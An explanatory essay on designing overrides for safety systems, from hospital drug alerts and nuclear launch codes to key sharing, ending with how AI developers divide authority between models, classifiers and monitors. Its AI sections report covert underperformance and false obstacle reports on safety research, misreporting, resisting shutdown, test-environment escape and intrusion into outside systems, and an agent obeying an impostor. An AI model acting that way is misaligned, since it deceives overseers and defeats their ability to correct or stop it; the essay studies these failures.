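Hospital prescribing software provides the best statistics on overrides, because it records every alert and the doctor's response. The 2006 review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, depending on the study.

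A high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless, since the alerts may be wrong. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode about 53%. The researchers checked a sample of these overrides against patients' records and judged 53% of the sample appropriate. So out of every 100 alerts, doctors rightly overrode about 28 and wrongly overrode about 25. A hard protection would have prevented the 25 mistakes but also blocked 28 good prescriptions.

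The average hides large differences between kinds of alert. The researchers judged 92% of overrides appropriate when the alert concerned an allergy, but only 12% when it concerned a dose for a patient with weak kidneys. Requiring the same effort to override both would make little sense. The hospital could remove many of the allergy alerts, such as those based on an old record of a mild reaction, and make the kidney alerts harder to dismiss.

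Wrong overrides harm patients, and even appropriate ones can end badly. In *Prospective Evaluation of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Over-Rides in the Intensive Care Unit* (2018), Wong and colleagues judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential injuries from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

### How much effort should an override take?

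An override that takes no effort soon becomes a habit, but if it takes too much, people give up on it when they need it. The nearly hard stop at Penn Medicine delayed treatment for four patients in this way. The 2018 review *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-Stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems*, by Powers and colleagues, found that hard stops generally changed what doctors did, but some of the studies also recorded workarounds and delays in care.

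The best amount of effort depends on the stakes. In a hypothetical example, a safety system issues 1,000 refusals, of which 100 are justified and 900 are wrongful.

| What the override requires | Justified refusals that people override | Wrongful refusals that people leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| One click | 80 | 10 |
| A typed reason | 40 | 60 |
| A call to a colleague | 10 | 300 |

Suppose that overriding a justified refusal does 20 units of harm and leaving a wrongful one in place does 1. The total harm is then 1,610 units if an override takes one click, 860 if it requires a typed reason and 500 if it requires a call, so requiring a call is best. If leaving a wrongful refusal in place does 5 units of harm instead, the totals are 1,650, 1,100 and 1,700, so requiring a typed reason is best and requiring a call is slightly worse than one click.

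Designers need to know how much harm delaying an override would do, which varies from case to case. One solution is to let the user choose between two routes. Normally, a doctor who wants to override an alert has to get a pharmacist's agreement first. In an emergency, she can declare one, give the drug at once and explain herself within a day. The emergency route needs a firm review, or people will use it when there is no emergency, and it should still exclude the few actions too dangerous for one person to take alone.

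The kind of effort an override requires also matters. ERA's *Other procedures (OTH)* describes a check on a train's data that the driver can overrule by holding down a button for two seconds. This prevents an accidental override, but a driver who is sure of the wrong data will still hold the button. Requiring a typed reason is not much better if the user can enter just a full stop. It is more useful to make the person supply a fact that would expose the likely mistake. At Illiopolis, the control system could have required the operator to enter the number of the reactor he meant to drain, then compared it with the one where he had connected the hose.

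The most reliable way to keep an override out of daily use is to have the system make fewer wrongful refusals. If the 900 in the example fell to 100, people would see the override screen about a fifth as often, and half of the refusals they saw would be justified, so they would have more reason to stop and read.

### Grounds from the machine, authority from the human

Slavkovik and colleagues propose two channels for robots and software agents that refuse commands. In one, the machine explains why it refused. In the other, the user shows that she is authorised to override the refusal and accepts liability for the result.

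The grounds a machine must give for refusing depend on the type of refusal. If the task is impossible, the machine provides a trace of what it tried and what happened. If it refuses for safety reasons, it must provide a safety analysis. If it refuses because another machine is due to do the job, it must give details of how the work is divided. If it refuses because of a law or an ethical rule, it has to identify the rule and the reason the rule exists. In every case it should show why it could not have decided otherwise, which is more demanding than explaining how it reached its decision.

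In the proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues, a user who wants to override a refusal based on safety or efficiency needs only to prove their authority and consent to liability. If the refusal is based on law or ethics, the user must contest the machine's grounds in a structured dialogue. Because an override also makes the machine reconsider the command, the dialogue needs a rule for when it ends, which the proposal leaves for later work. Without that rule, the dialogue between a passenger and the machine could continue throughout an emergency.

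Specific grounds could have helped in both accidents. The operator at Illiopolis knew that the valve would not open, but he believed the reactor was empty. A message at the valve that the reactor was full and under pressure would have contradicted that belief. The nurse at Vanderbilt needed to see that she was about to take out a paralysing drug that nobody had ordered for her patient.

The machine's stated reasons can also mislead the user, because a detailed safety analysis may be very persuasive even when it relies on a faulty sensor. Ghanem's advice that reviewers record their own judgement first would help here too. The user could state what she wants to do, to which equipment and on what evidence, and the machine could then show its own evidence and point out where it differs from hers. This takes longer, so it suits a process that is already paused better than a car about to crash.

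Requiring users to accept liability for an override is the weakest part of the proposal. It may discourage a user who suspects she is taking a risk, but it will not discourage one who confidently misreads the situation. It could also put the blame for the system's failures on a nurse who cannot do her job without the override. An employer that makes overriding part of routine work should share the liability for it.

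Slavkovik and colleagues also suggest that a machine could learn from past overrides. For example, a driverless car might stop letting people take over at night if there had been too many accidents when they did. But the car might wrongly attribute to drivers the accidents that its own late handovers had caused, and then shut out the people who could correct it. The record should prompt a review instead of an automatic limit, and a person outside the car should decide whether to restrict the override.

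## Should knowledge of how to override be kept secret?

The operator at Illiopolis could defeat the interlock because he knew that an air hose would open the valve. Telling fewer people about such methods prevents some misuse, but it can also leave people in an emergency without an override they need.

### Four things to restrict

A company can restrict four different things about an override. The examples here concern a reactor that a safety system has halted.

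| What the company restricts | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the override exists | Operators think nobody can release the reactor early | Nobody asks for it, or people improvise something worse |
| Knowledge of how it works | Only two engineers know the release procedure | Neither is there at 3 a.m. |
| The credential that operates it | The release panel needs a key, card or code | Someone loses it or can't get to it |
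| The authority to use it | Only the safety officer may approve a release | Nobody can reach the officer |

Hiding an override's existence is the hardest of these to justify, because people who don't know a release is possible won't phone the person who can perform it. Hiding the safety system itself causes a similar problem. Boeing had not told airline crews that MCAS existed, so they had no reason to practise stopping it.

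A company can restrict who may use an override without hiding how it works. Every train driver can know how the ETCS override works and still need a signaller's instruction to use it. Announcing who holds the authority also helps people find that person and makes impersonation harder.

### What secrecy gains and costs

Limiting who can operate an override reduces the number of people who can misuse it. It can also protect staff from threats. Some shops post a sign saying that staff cannot open the safe, which deters robbers only because it tells them about the restriction. Fear of coercion is also why the cockpit lock on Germanwings Flight 9525 let a pilot refuse the emergency code.

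An override that few people know about is also less likely to become a habit. But if staff need an override every day, as the nurses at Vanderbilt did, hiding it would leave the wrongful refusals in place.

The main drawback of secrecy is that the people present may not know how to override the system. Suppose one in ten of a plant's workers knows how to release a halted machine, and four workers are on the night shift. If the company assigns shifts without regard to who knows how, there is about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of the four does.

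Knowledge of the procedure can also be lost as people leave. If only two engineers know it and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that both will have left within five years is about 31%.

Secrecy also hides defects, because the people who might notice a flaw never see the design. A maintenance worker who had read the release procedure might have pointed out that its emergency telephone number no longer works.

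### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now a basic rule of cryptography, was that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

The designer of an override should assume that the way it works will become known. If 40 people know the method and each has a 1% chance of giving it away in any year, the chance that it stays secret for five years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Armies have a similar problem with ciphers. They have to give cipher equipment and manuals to thousands of people, so the enemy will probably get hold of them. An army can replace a key in minutes, but replacing the whole method may take years.

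The principle also gives a test for physical overrides. An override passes if an outsider would still need a key or someone's approval to use it after a former employee published the manual. The override at Illiopolis would have failed, because the hose worked for anyone who connected it.

Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A cipher's key can be too long to guess, but an override code must be short enough for people under stress to type by hand. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, and an intruder who tries one every five seconds will find it within 14 hours. If the panel locks after ten wrong attempts, the intruder's chance falls to 1 in 1,000, but a flustered authorized operator may also lock it.

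An override that nobody can operate has failed completely, unlike a message that nobody can decipher, which is at least still secret. The designer of an override therefore has to worry about locking out legitimate users as much as about letting in intruders. Holding a valid key also doesn't make an operator right. An operator who wrongly believes he is at the correct reactor will use his key to open the wrong one.

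Kerckhoffs's principle allows some details to stay secret. Keeping the wiring diagram or the guards' timetable private may slow an intruder down, which is useful as long as the override would still be secure if an intruder learned them.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case of the conflict between access and restriction. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, they must always work when the US president authorises their use and never detonate otherwise, which insiders call the "always/never rule". A lock prevents their use unless someone enters the right code.

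A permissive action link is a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. Crews of land-based missiles also need a launch code, which arrives from outside with the order. At least two trained people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other.

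The US Department of Energy's public order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires nuclear weapons to have features that allow timely authorised use while preventing or delaying unauthorised detonation, with more detailed requirements in a classified attachment. The order also calls for research into making unauthorised use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon. This goal is close to Kerckhoffs's, because a thief who understood the design would still be unable to use the weapon.

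The "always" and "never" requirements conflict. A code that only a few people hold might not reach the crew during an attack, but one that many people hold restricts very little.

#### The code of eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, argued that the US Air Force had once resolved this conflict by giving up on "never". Blair (2015) writes that before 1977, crews could unlock their Minuteman missiles only if a panel in the launch centre showed eight zeros, that the panel was always set that way, and that every crew knew the code.

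The Air Force denied this. When the House Armed Services Committee asked, the military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair answered with documents. A 1973 manual says that the code switches would normally be set to 00000000, and its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The 1978 version adds one. The declassified official history for 1977 describes a program to remove the unlocking code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead. The Air Force wanted to let one of the two crew members sleep on duty and had to make sure the other could not launch alone.

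These documents are strong evidence that earlier crews had everything they needed to unlock the missiles. The denial could still be literally true if it means only that no crew ever unlocked a missile in order to fire it.

Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the history of these locks, points out in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that an earlier note by Blair confused permissive action links with the separate "use control systems" that govern launches. The all-zero code is therefore not evidence about the locks on other weapons, such as bombs stored in Europe.

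Blair thought the Air Force chose the zeros because it feared a delayed launch more than an unauthorised one. Bellovin (2025) adds in *When your security is too secure* that senior generals distrusted President Kennedy, who had ordered the locks. They took the order as a sign that he distrusted them too. Both explanations suggest that people will make a restriction ineffective if they think it will stop them from doing their job.

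The crews still had to turn two keys several metres apart within a few seconds. Bellovin had read that launch officers worked out how one person could turn both with a spoon and a piece of string. The people who worked with the equipment every day understood its weaknesses, as Kerckhoffs would have expected.

If Blair is right, secrecy hid the defect for about 15 years. Anyone outside the Air Force who had learned the code would have seen at once that it added no protection.

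### Sharing a key

In a threshold scheme, any *k* of *n* key-holders can together authorise an action. A door with two locks and two keys is a simple example, with *k* and *n* both equal to 2.

Cryptographers can do the same with a secret number, using a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and give each holder one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two points determine the line, so any two holders can work out where it crosses the axis. One point isn't enough, because lines through it cross the axis at every possible height. To require three holders, use a parabola, which takes three points to determine. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a holder with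 too few points learns nothing at all about the secret.)

If each holder is reachable with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of reaching at least *k* of *n* is

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. The same formula gives the risk of misuse if *p* is instead the probability that a holder is compromised, for instance because someone has bribed them or stolen their key.

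Take five holders, each reachable with probability 0.8 and compromised with probability 0.05:

| Holders needed | Enough are reachable | Enough are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| Any two | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Any three | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| Any four | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| All five | 32.8% | 0.00003% |

Requiring two holders instead of one reduces availability very little and cuts the exposure to a tenth of what it was. Requiring all five would make the override unavailable about two-thirds of the time.

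The best number of holders to require depends on what each kind of failure costs. Suppose a company needs the override once, failing to get it would cost $1 million, and misuse would cost $10 million. The expected loss is about $2.3 million if any one holder is enough, $233,000 with two, $70,000 with three and $263,000 with four, so the company should require three. If people might be trapped inside the machine and the company counts a failure to override as a $100 million loss, the expected losses for one, two and three holders are $2.3 million, $0.9 million and $5.8 million, so it should require two. For a stop that is safe to make, misuse costs so little that any one person should be enough.

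#### When holders fail together

The table assumes that holders are reachable or compromised independently, which may not be true. A storm may cut off everyone who lives in the same town. One supervisor may be able to put pressure on all five. If the holders keep their keys in the same password manager, a single theft compromises every key.

Even a small risk shared by all the holders can outweigh their separate risks. If there is a 1% chance that one attack compromises all five holders, the chance of exposure when any three are enough rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding more holders hardly helps, because the same attack would reach them too. Choosing holders who are in different places, have different employers and use different computer systems helps more.

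Experts can also misjudge this balance. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research could not read the result of its own election, because decrypting it required key parts from all three trustees and one had permanently lost his. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptologists had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

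The journalist Graham Turner reports that for the rerun they adopted clearer written procedures and a scheme in which any two of three trustees are enough. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key (an invented figure), a scheme that needs all three fails 5.9% of the time, while one that needs any two fails 0.12% of the time. However, two dishonest trustees could now read votes they should not see.

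### The safe that would not open

A threshold scheme doesn't prevent a lockout if every holder depends on the same door. The internet's domain name system tells computers which numerical address belongs to a name, and digital signatures let them check that the answer is genuine. Trust in those signatures begins with one root key. Four times a year, staff and outside key-holders meet in a secure room to use it. The root key isn't an override, but its keepers must also keep strangers away from it without locking themselves out.

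On 11 February 2020, the day before a Root Key Signing Key ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff found that they could not open one of the safes that hold the devices containing the key (IANA, *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed*, 2020). Some participants had already flown in (Schneier, *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*, 2020). A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock (The Register, 2020). On 15 February, Davies (*Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, 2020) announced that the safe was open and that the ceremony would begin at midnight UTC, about three days late.

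The delay did no harm. Each ceremony normally produces three months of signatures, so the service did not depend on holding it that day, and the organisers had a second, identical facility in Virginia. A delay of that kind would not be safe at a reactor with four hours of emergency cooling.

Two months later, the pandemic kept the key-holders away. The board of ICANN, the organisation responsible for the system, warned of a high risk of widespread outages if too few people could meet, with trouble possible by July (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*). Four outside representatives sent their safe deposit keys to staff, who acted for them (Digital Watch, 2020, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*). The ceremony covered nine months instead of three.

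This kept the system working but made it less independent, because one organisation's staff now held keys meant for outsiders. It was reasonable as a temporary exception that the organisers announced in advance. If a plant did the same every night, its threshold scheme would no longer provide an independent check.

### Breaking the glass

Break-glass access is an emergency route that people can use without asking first but cannot use unnoticed. The name comes from fire alarms behind a pane of glass. A company might set it up as follows:

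1. It stores an emergency credential in a sealed box or a separate computer account.
2. Anyone in a named group may use the credential without approval.
3. Using it immediately alerts other people and starts a record of what the user does.
4. Someone else reviews the record soon afterwards, and the company replaces the credential.

Because the review comes afterwards, break-glass access suits acts that people can reverse, or whose worst result is tolerable.

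For more dangerous acts, a company could add a waiting period, so that a release started by one of the five holders takes effect after 30 minutes unless another objects. If the other four are each reachable with probability 0.8, the chance that none hears about it in time is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A compromised holder could block a release that people urgently need by objecting, so a second holder should be able to overrule the objection.

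#### Practising with the emergency tools

The emergency route has to work when the normal one does not. *Design for Recovery* (Joyner, McCune and colleagues), a chapter of a book by Google engineers, advises against emergency credentials that depend on the usual login services, since those may have caused the emergency. It also warns that short-lived credentials, though normally good practice, can expire before an outage ends. Google therefore has to make its emergency credentials last longer than any outage it expects, and accept the added risk of theft.

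People may also have forgotten how to use the tools. Joyner and colleagues recommend mandatory practice at set intervals and emergency procedures that resemble everyday work as closely as possible. Google built an emergency mode into the browser extensions that its staff already used for remote access.

The company had learned how badly an unpractised recovery can go. A Hacker News discussion quotes another chapter of the same book, about an internal password manager that failed. Restarting it required a smart card from a safe, and according to commenters, the combination was stored in the password manager. Engineers in Australia drilled their safe open in an hour, while a colleague in California knew the combination to the safe there by heart. The cards still produced an error, and the team took another hour to realise that a green light on the reader did not mean they had inserted the card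 correctly.

One commenter notes that nobody had restarted the service in five years. A single rehearsal would probably have exposed both the circular dependence and the misleading light.

### A stranger with the owner's name

A credential restricts an override only if the system checks it properly. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study led by Natalie Shapira, tested this with an AI agent that took instructions through the chat service Discord. Someone other than the owner claimed to be the agent's creator, then changed his display name to "Chris", the name the owner used. The agent refused him in the channel where it had already noticed his behaviour.

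He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that the agent judged who he was mainly from his display name and tone, accepted him as the owner, and began preparing to shut down the system at his request.

Anyone can copy a display name, so the agent had accepted public information as proof of identity. The study suggests putting the owner's permanent user ID, which Discord users cannot change, into the agent's instructions. This would help, but the agent would still have to compare the IDs every time. A separate program that checks the ID before passing on any shutdown or release command would not depend on the agent's judgement.

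Letting strangers stop an agent can be riskier than letting anyone press the stop button on an escalator. Only people in the station can reach that button, and they can see whether someone is in danger, whereas a chat channel may be open to thousands of people who can't. If the same weak check protects the restart command, a stranger could also restart an agent that its owner has stopped.

Some AI models have acted against shutdown in tests, so an override should not depend on the system it overrides.

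### Conditions for harmless restriction

Restricting an override need not weaken it if five conditions hold. Suppose, for example, that a company lets the monitor in its data centre park 30 computing jobs at once because staff can release them within an hour, and that a release requires any two of five key-holders.

| Condition | How the company could check it |
|---|---|
| People know the override exists | Ask job owners whom they would call about a parked job |
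| Holders can reach it in time | Call at 3 a.m. on a holiday and time the release of all 30 jobs |
| Holders have rehearsed it | Choose two at random and have them release a test job without help |
| It is independent of what it overrides | Switch off the monitor and the normal login system, then try the release |
| The company can replace its parts | Declare one key stolen and one holder gone, and see how long a new key and holder take |

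Most of these checks take little time or money, and none requires the company to reveal a key. The 3 a.m. call is probably the most worth repeating, because if the release became slower, the monitor's limit would have to be lowered.

Twenty successful drills in a row would not justify letting the monitor park more jobs, because an override that failed 1 time in 20 would still have about a 36% chance of working in all 20.

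## How do AI developers divide authority between models, monitors and staff?

Some AI developers now run systems that closely resemble the invented monitor in the data centre. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, safety decisions happen in three places. The model can decline a request. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise dangerous requests, can block a request or send it to another model. Monitors and staff can stop a job already running. Correcting a mistake requires different steps in each case.

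### What a model may refuse

OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts them by how easily someone can set them aside:

| Level of rule | What can set it aside |
|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation, not even a message from OpenAI |
| System | A system message from OpenAI |
| Developer | An explicit instruction from the company that built the product |
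| User | An explicit instruction from the user or that company |
| Guideline | A hint, such as a request to talk like a pirate, which implies that swearing is fine |

Users have no authority to override OpenAI's root rules. Most of these rules forbid something, such as contributing to a catastrophe or to direct physical harm, and the model should not let a user's commands or moral arguments change how it interprets them. Only OpenAI can change how the model applies a root rule, by rewriting the rule or retraining the model, and it does neither during a conversation.

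OpenAI says its models should do nothing if two root rules conflict. This treats inaction as the safe state, which is usually right for a chatbot but less reliable for an agent in the middle of a task. An agent that deletes an old customer database and stops before filling the new one leaves its user worse off than if it had never started.

The software around the model labels each message as coming from OpenAI, a developer, a user or a tool, so nobody gains authority just by claiming it in a message. Text from web pages and tools has no authority unless someone with authority grants it. The agent that accepted a stranger as its owner because of his display name lacked this protection.

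OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. The AI commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the ranking is essentially unchanged, but a new section requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and to voice any disagreement. Models also may not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from root to user level, so users can now explicitly set it aside. Thezvi regrets this change, which could matter when the side effects fall on someone outside the conversation.

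One of the new rules covers users who want to restrict themselves. If a user tells the model not to let her order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model should check with her first, then order it if she says she wants it anyway. This is a soft protection, and thezvi would like users to be able to choose one that is harder to undo. A hard version would need a time limit or a second person who could lift it, since the user may have a good reason for changing her mind.

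Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lets the model decline a task as a conscientious objector. Claude may state its disagreement, but may not act on it through deception, sabotage, deliberately weak work or resistance to shutdown and retraining. OpenAI's Model Spec puts more emphasis on rules and less on character, but it also lets the model refuse tasks and forbids resistance.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always behave that way. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in September the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after tests in which the model had sometimes carried on without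 asking permission and had misreported what it had done.

### Why refusal is allowed and resistance is not

The worst result of an open refusal is usually that a task stays undone. The user knows the model refused, so she can supply missing facts, try another tool or do the work herself. If the model was right to refuse, it has at least avoided helping with something harmful.

Resistance has no comparable limit. A model that deceives its operators makes them slower to notice its mistakes, and one that disables its monitor or evades shutdown may leave them unable to stop it. Such a model would have more power than the people trying to correct it, as the original MCAS did. A model can also be wrong about why it should resist. For example, it may conclude from a few files that its user is committing fraud, when an accountant could quickly give an innocent explanation.

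Refusal still has drawbacks. The Penn Medicine alert, for example, delayed some patients' drugs. With a model, there is the added problem that every copy tends to make the same mistake. Someone wrongly turned away by a human clerk can try a second clerk, but a second copy of a model will probably give the same answer as the first. The user then needs a different model or a person, and these may become harder to find as people rely on a few models for more of their work.

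Refusal can also become a means of control. A model that did most of a company's work could steer the company by choosing which projects to help with. To limit this power, a model that refuses a task should only withdraw its help from that task, and not bargain for anything in return.

Slavkovik and colleagues would let an authorised user who accepts liability overrule an ethical refusal, whereas OpenAI's root rules allow no such override. The stricter approach makes sense for a public chatbot, because an anonymous user's promise to accept liability is worth very little, but it makes less sense for a known employee working in a secured laboratory. OpenAI's safety researchers ran into this problem in 2026.

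### Refusals that nobody sees

In August 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released the following month, was oddly bad at safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. One project, on how to test models for sabotage, made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model.

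The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* describes a test in which OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. The researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like work to make AI more capable. They graded the results against a list of items that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items on the safety version and about 16% on the other. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

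The researchers then removed groups of attempts to see what accounted for the gap:

| Attempts included | Gap between the two versions |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without attempts whose recorded reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without attempts whose reasoning showed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from attempts in which the model neither refused nor recorded a decision to do less. Ethical doubt was usually the only visible sign. The last row does not prove that the doubt caused the poor work, since tasks that raise doubts may differ in other ways.

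OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. The gap grew by half when the instructions told the model to be careful. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thinks the model was uncomfortable with jobs such as training other models to break their own rules. The AI researcher Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would have told the user it did not want to help. Both may be right, because well-meant scruples can still lead to concealment.

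The training may have encouraged the concealment. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. In some tests, one of the graders scored quietly doing less higher than either refusing openly or finishing the job. OpenAI could not establish that this grader was the cause, but a developer that penalises open refusals more heavily than poor work should expect models to do poor work instead of refusing.

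Staff cannot override a model's hidden refusal, because they don't know it has refused. Every safeguard that depends on a reason, a record or a review also fails. The researcher on the stalled project had the authority to insist, reassure the model or take the task elsewhere, but at first had no reason to do so. The researcher could also have wrongly concluded that a working method had failed, and abandoned it.

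Hidden refusals can waste more of researchers' time than open ones, even if they are rarer. In OpenAI's internal use, Astra openly refused 1.63% of safety requests. In another 0.25%, its reasoning showed a decision to withhold help without telling the user. That is about 16 open refusals and 2.5 hidden ones per 1,000 requests. If an open refusal delays a researcher by ten minutes, while they try another model, and a hidden one wastes two working days, the open refusals would waste less than 3 hours in total and the hidden ones 40. The real number of hidden refusals may be higher, because the count includes only those the model stated in its reasoning.

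OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions where staff noticed it. A monitor can detect a forbidden action fairly directly, but detecting missing effort requires a benchmark for how well the model could have done. The paired tasks provided one. A laboratory could make a similar comparison in daily work by also giving a random sample of tasks to a second model, although two models with similar training might both hold back.

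Later models have not clearly solved the problem. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two successors were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

### Filters in front of the model

A classifier can stop a request even if the model would have answered it. In June 2026, Anthropic released one of its most capable models in two versions, as Perez describes. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards in the other version, Claude Mythos 5, and gave it to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers.

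Wrongly diverting a request to a weaker model does less harm than wrongly blocking it, so the filter can be more cautious. A student who asks how a virus enters a cell can probably still get a good answer, and someone who wants help with a weapon gets a less capable assistant.

The number of wrongful stops can be large even when the rate is low. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. For a service with 10 million requests a day (an invented figure), that would be 38,000 more refusals a day, nearly all of them probably wrongful because dangerous requests are rare. If the service diverted those requests to a weaker model instead, and that model could handle 80% of them, 7,600 requests a day would still not get a good answer. The Fable 5 classifiers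 cover more subjects, so the 2025 figure does not show how often they are wrong.

Users need to know when a filter has sent their request to a weaker model. Suppose an engineer asks for a security check of her code, and the weaker model finds nothing. If she believes the stronger model checked it, she may wrongly conclude that the code is safe. An undisclosed diversion has the same defect as Astra's hidden refusals, but it is much easier to fix, because the developer can add a notice.

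Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders both ask for help finding weaknesses in programs, and differ in what they do with them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it warned that its extra checks "can sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). A better classifier can reduce these errors only so far, because the text of a request may not reveal its purpose.

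#### Access for verified users

Knowing who is asking can help when a request is ambiguous, which is a reason to give verified defenders a less restricted model. This access resembles an override granted in advance, but it is closer to a bypass because it lifts part of the protection from all of a user's requests, not just one. It therefore needs the same limits as a bypass, covering which safeguards remain, how long the access lasts, and who checks how people use it.

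The Mythos programme restricts access mainly by choosing its members. According to Perez, it has had roughly fifty partner organisations since early April 2026, with more to follow, and is run with the government. An organisation is easier to hold to account than an anonymous user, and it has a reputation to lose. But it also contains many people, any of whom could misuse the access or lose a password. If each of 50 organisations has a 1% chance of a compromised account in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 39%, so the other safeguards have to be strong enough to hold when an account is compromised.

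Advance approval does little for defenders who need access before they have been approved. A small hospital attacked on a Saturday night needs help within hours, and its staff may never have heard of the programme. An emergency route could give such applicants limited access, such as permission to analyse only their own systems, while someone verifies them. Rejected applicants also need a way to appeal to someone outside the team that rejected them, because that team will be blamed if an account is misused but not if a rejected hospital fails to stop an attack.

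Approval did not guarantee access either. When a government directive in June led Anthropic to withdraw both versions, the verified defenders lost theirs too.

### Halting a job that is already running

OpenAI set a rule in August 2026 for what to do when a monitor raises an alarm during training or testing. This followed an incident in July in which its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the sequence:

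1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces one at a time.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the course of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to its safety, security and research teams.
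4. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. That is sensible for a training run, which can usually resume from a saved copy, so a wrongful pause mostly wastes time and money. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

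#### Two and a half hours

The rule failed within five weeks. On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, well within the target, and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run continued until someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI explained that the run had failed to stop by itself, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

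OpenAI had a working alarm and people with the authority to act. But the staff expected the machine to stop the run, so when it did not, they could conclude that no stop was necessary. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule about silence was meant to prevent this kind of inference. An acknowledgement button has a similar weakness because it records that someone has seen the alert but not what they decided. A better screen would offer the reviewer only two choices, to stop the run or to state why the alert is false, and would stop the run automatically if the reviewer chose neither in time.

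OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and some other uses of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

#### Control Room

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to its model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number. A job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough.
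2. Whenever the job asks for output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the number is still valid.
3. If a person or a monitoring system orders a stop, Control Room marks the number as stopped.
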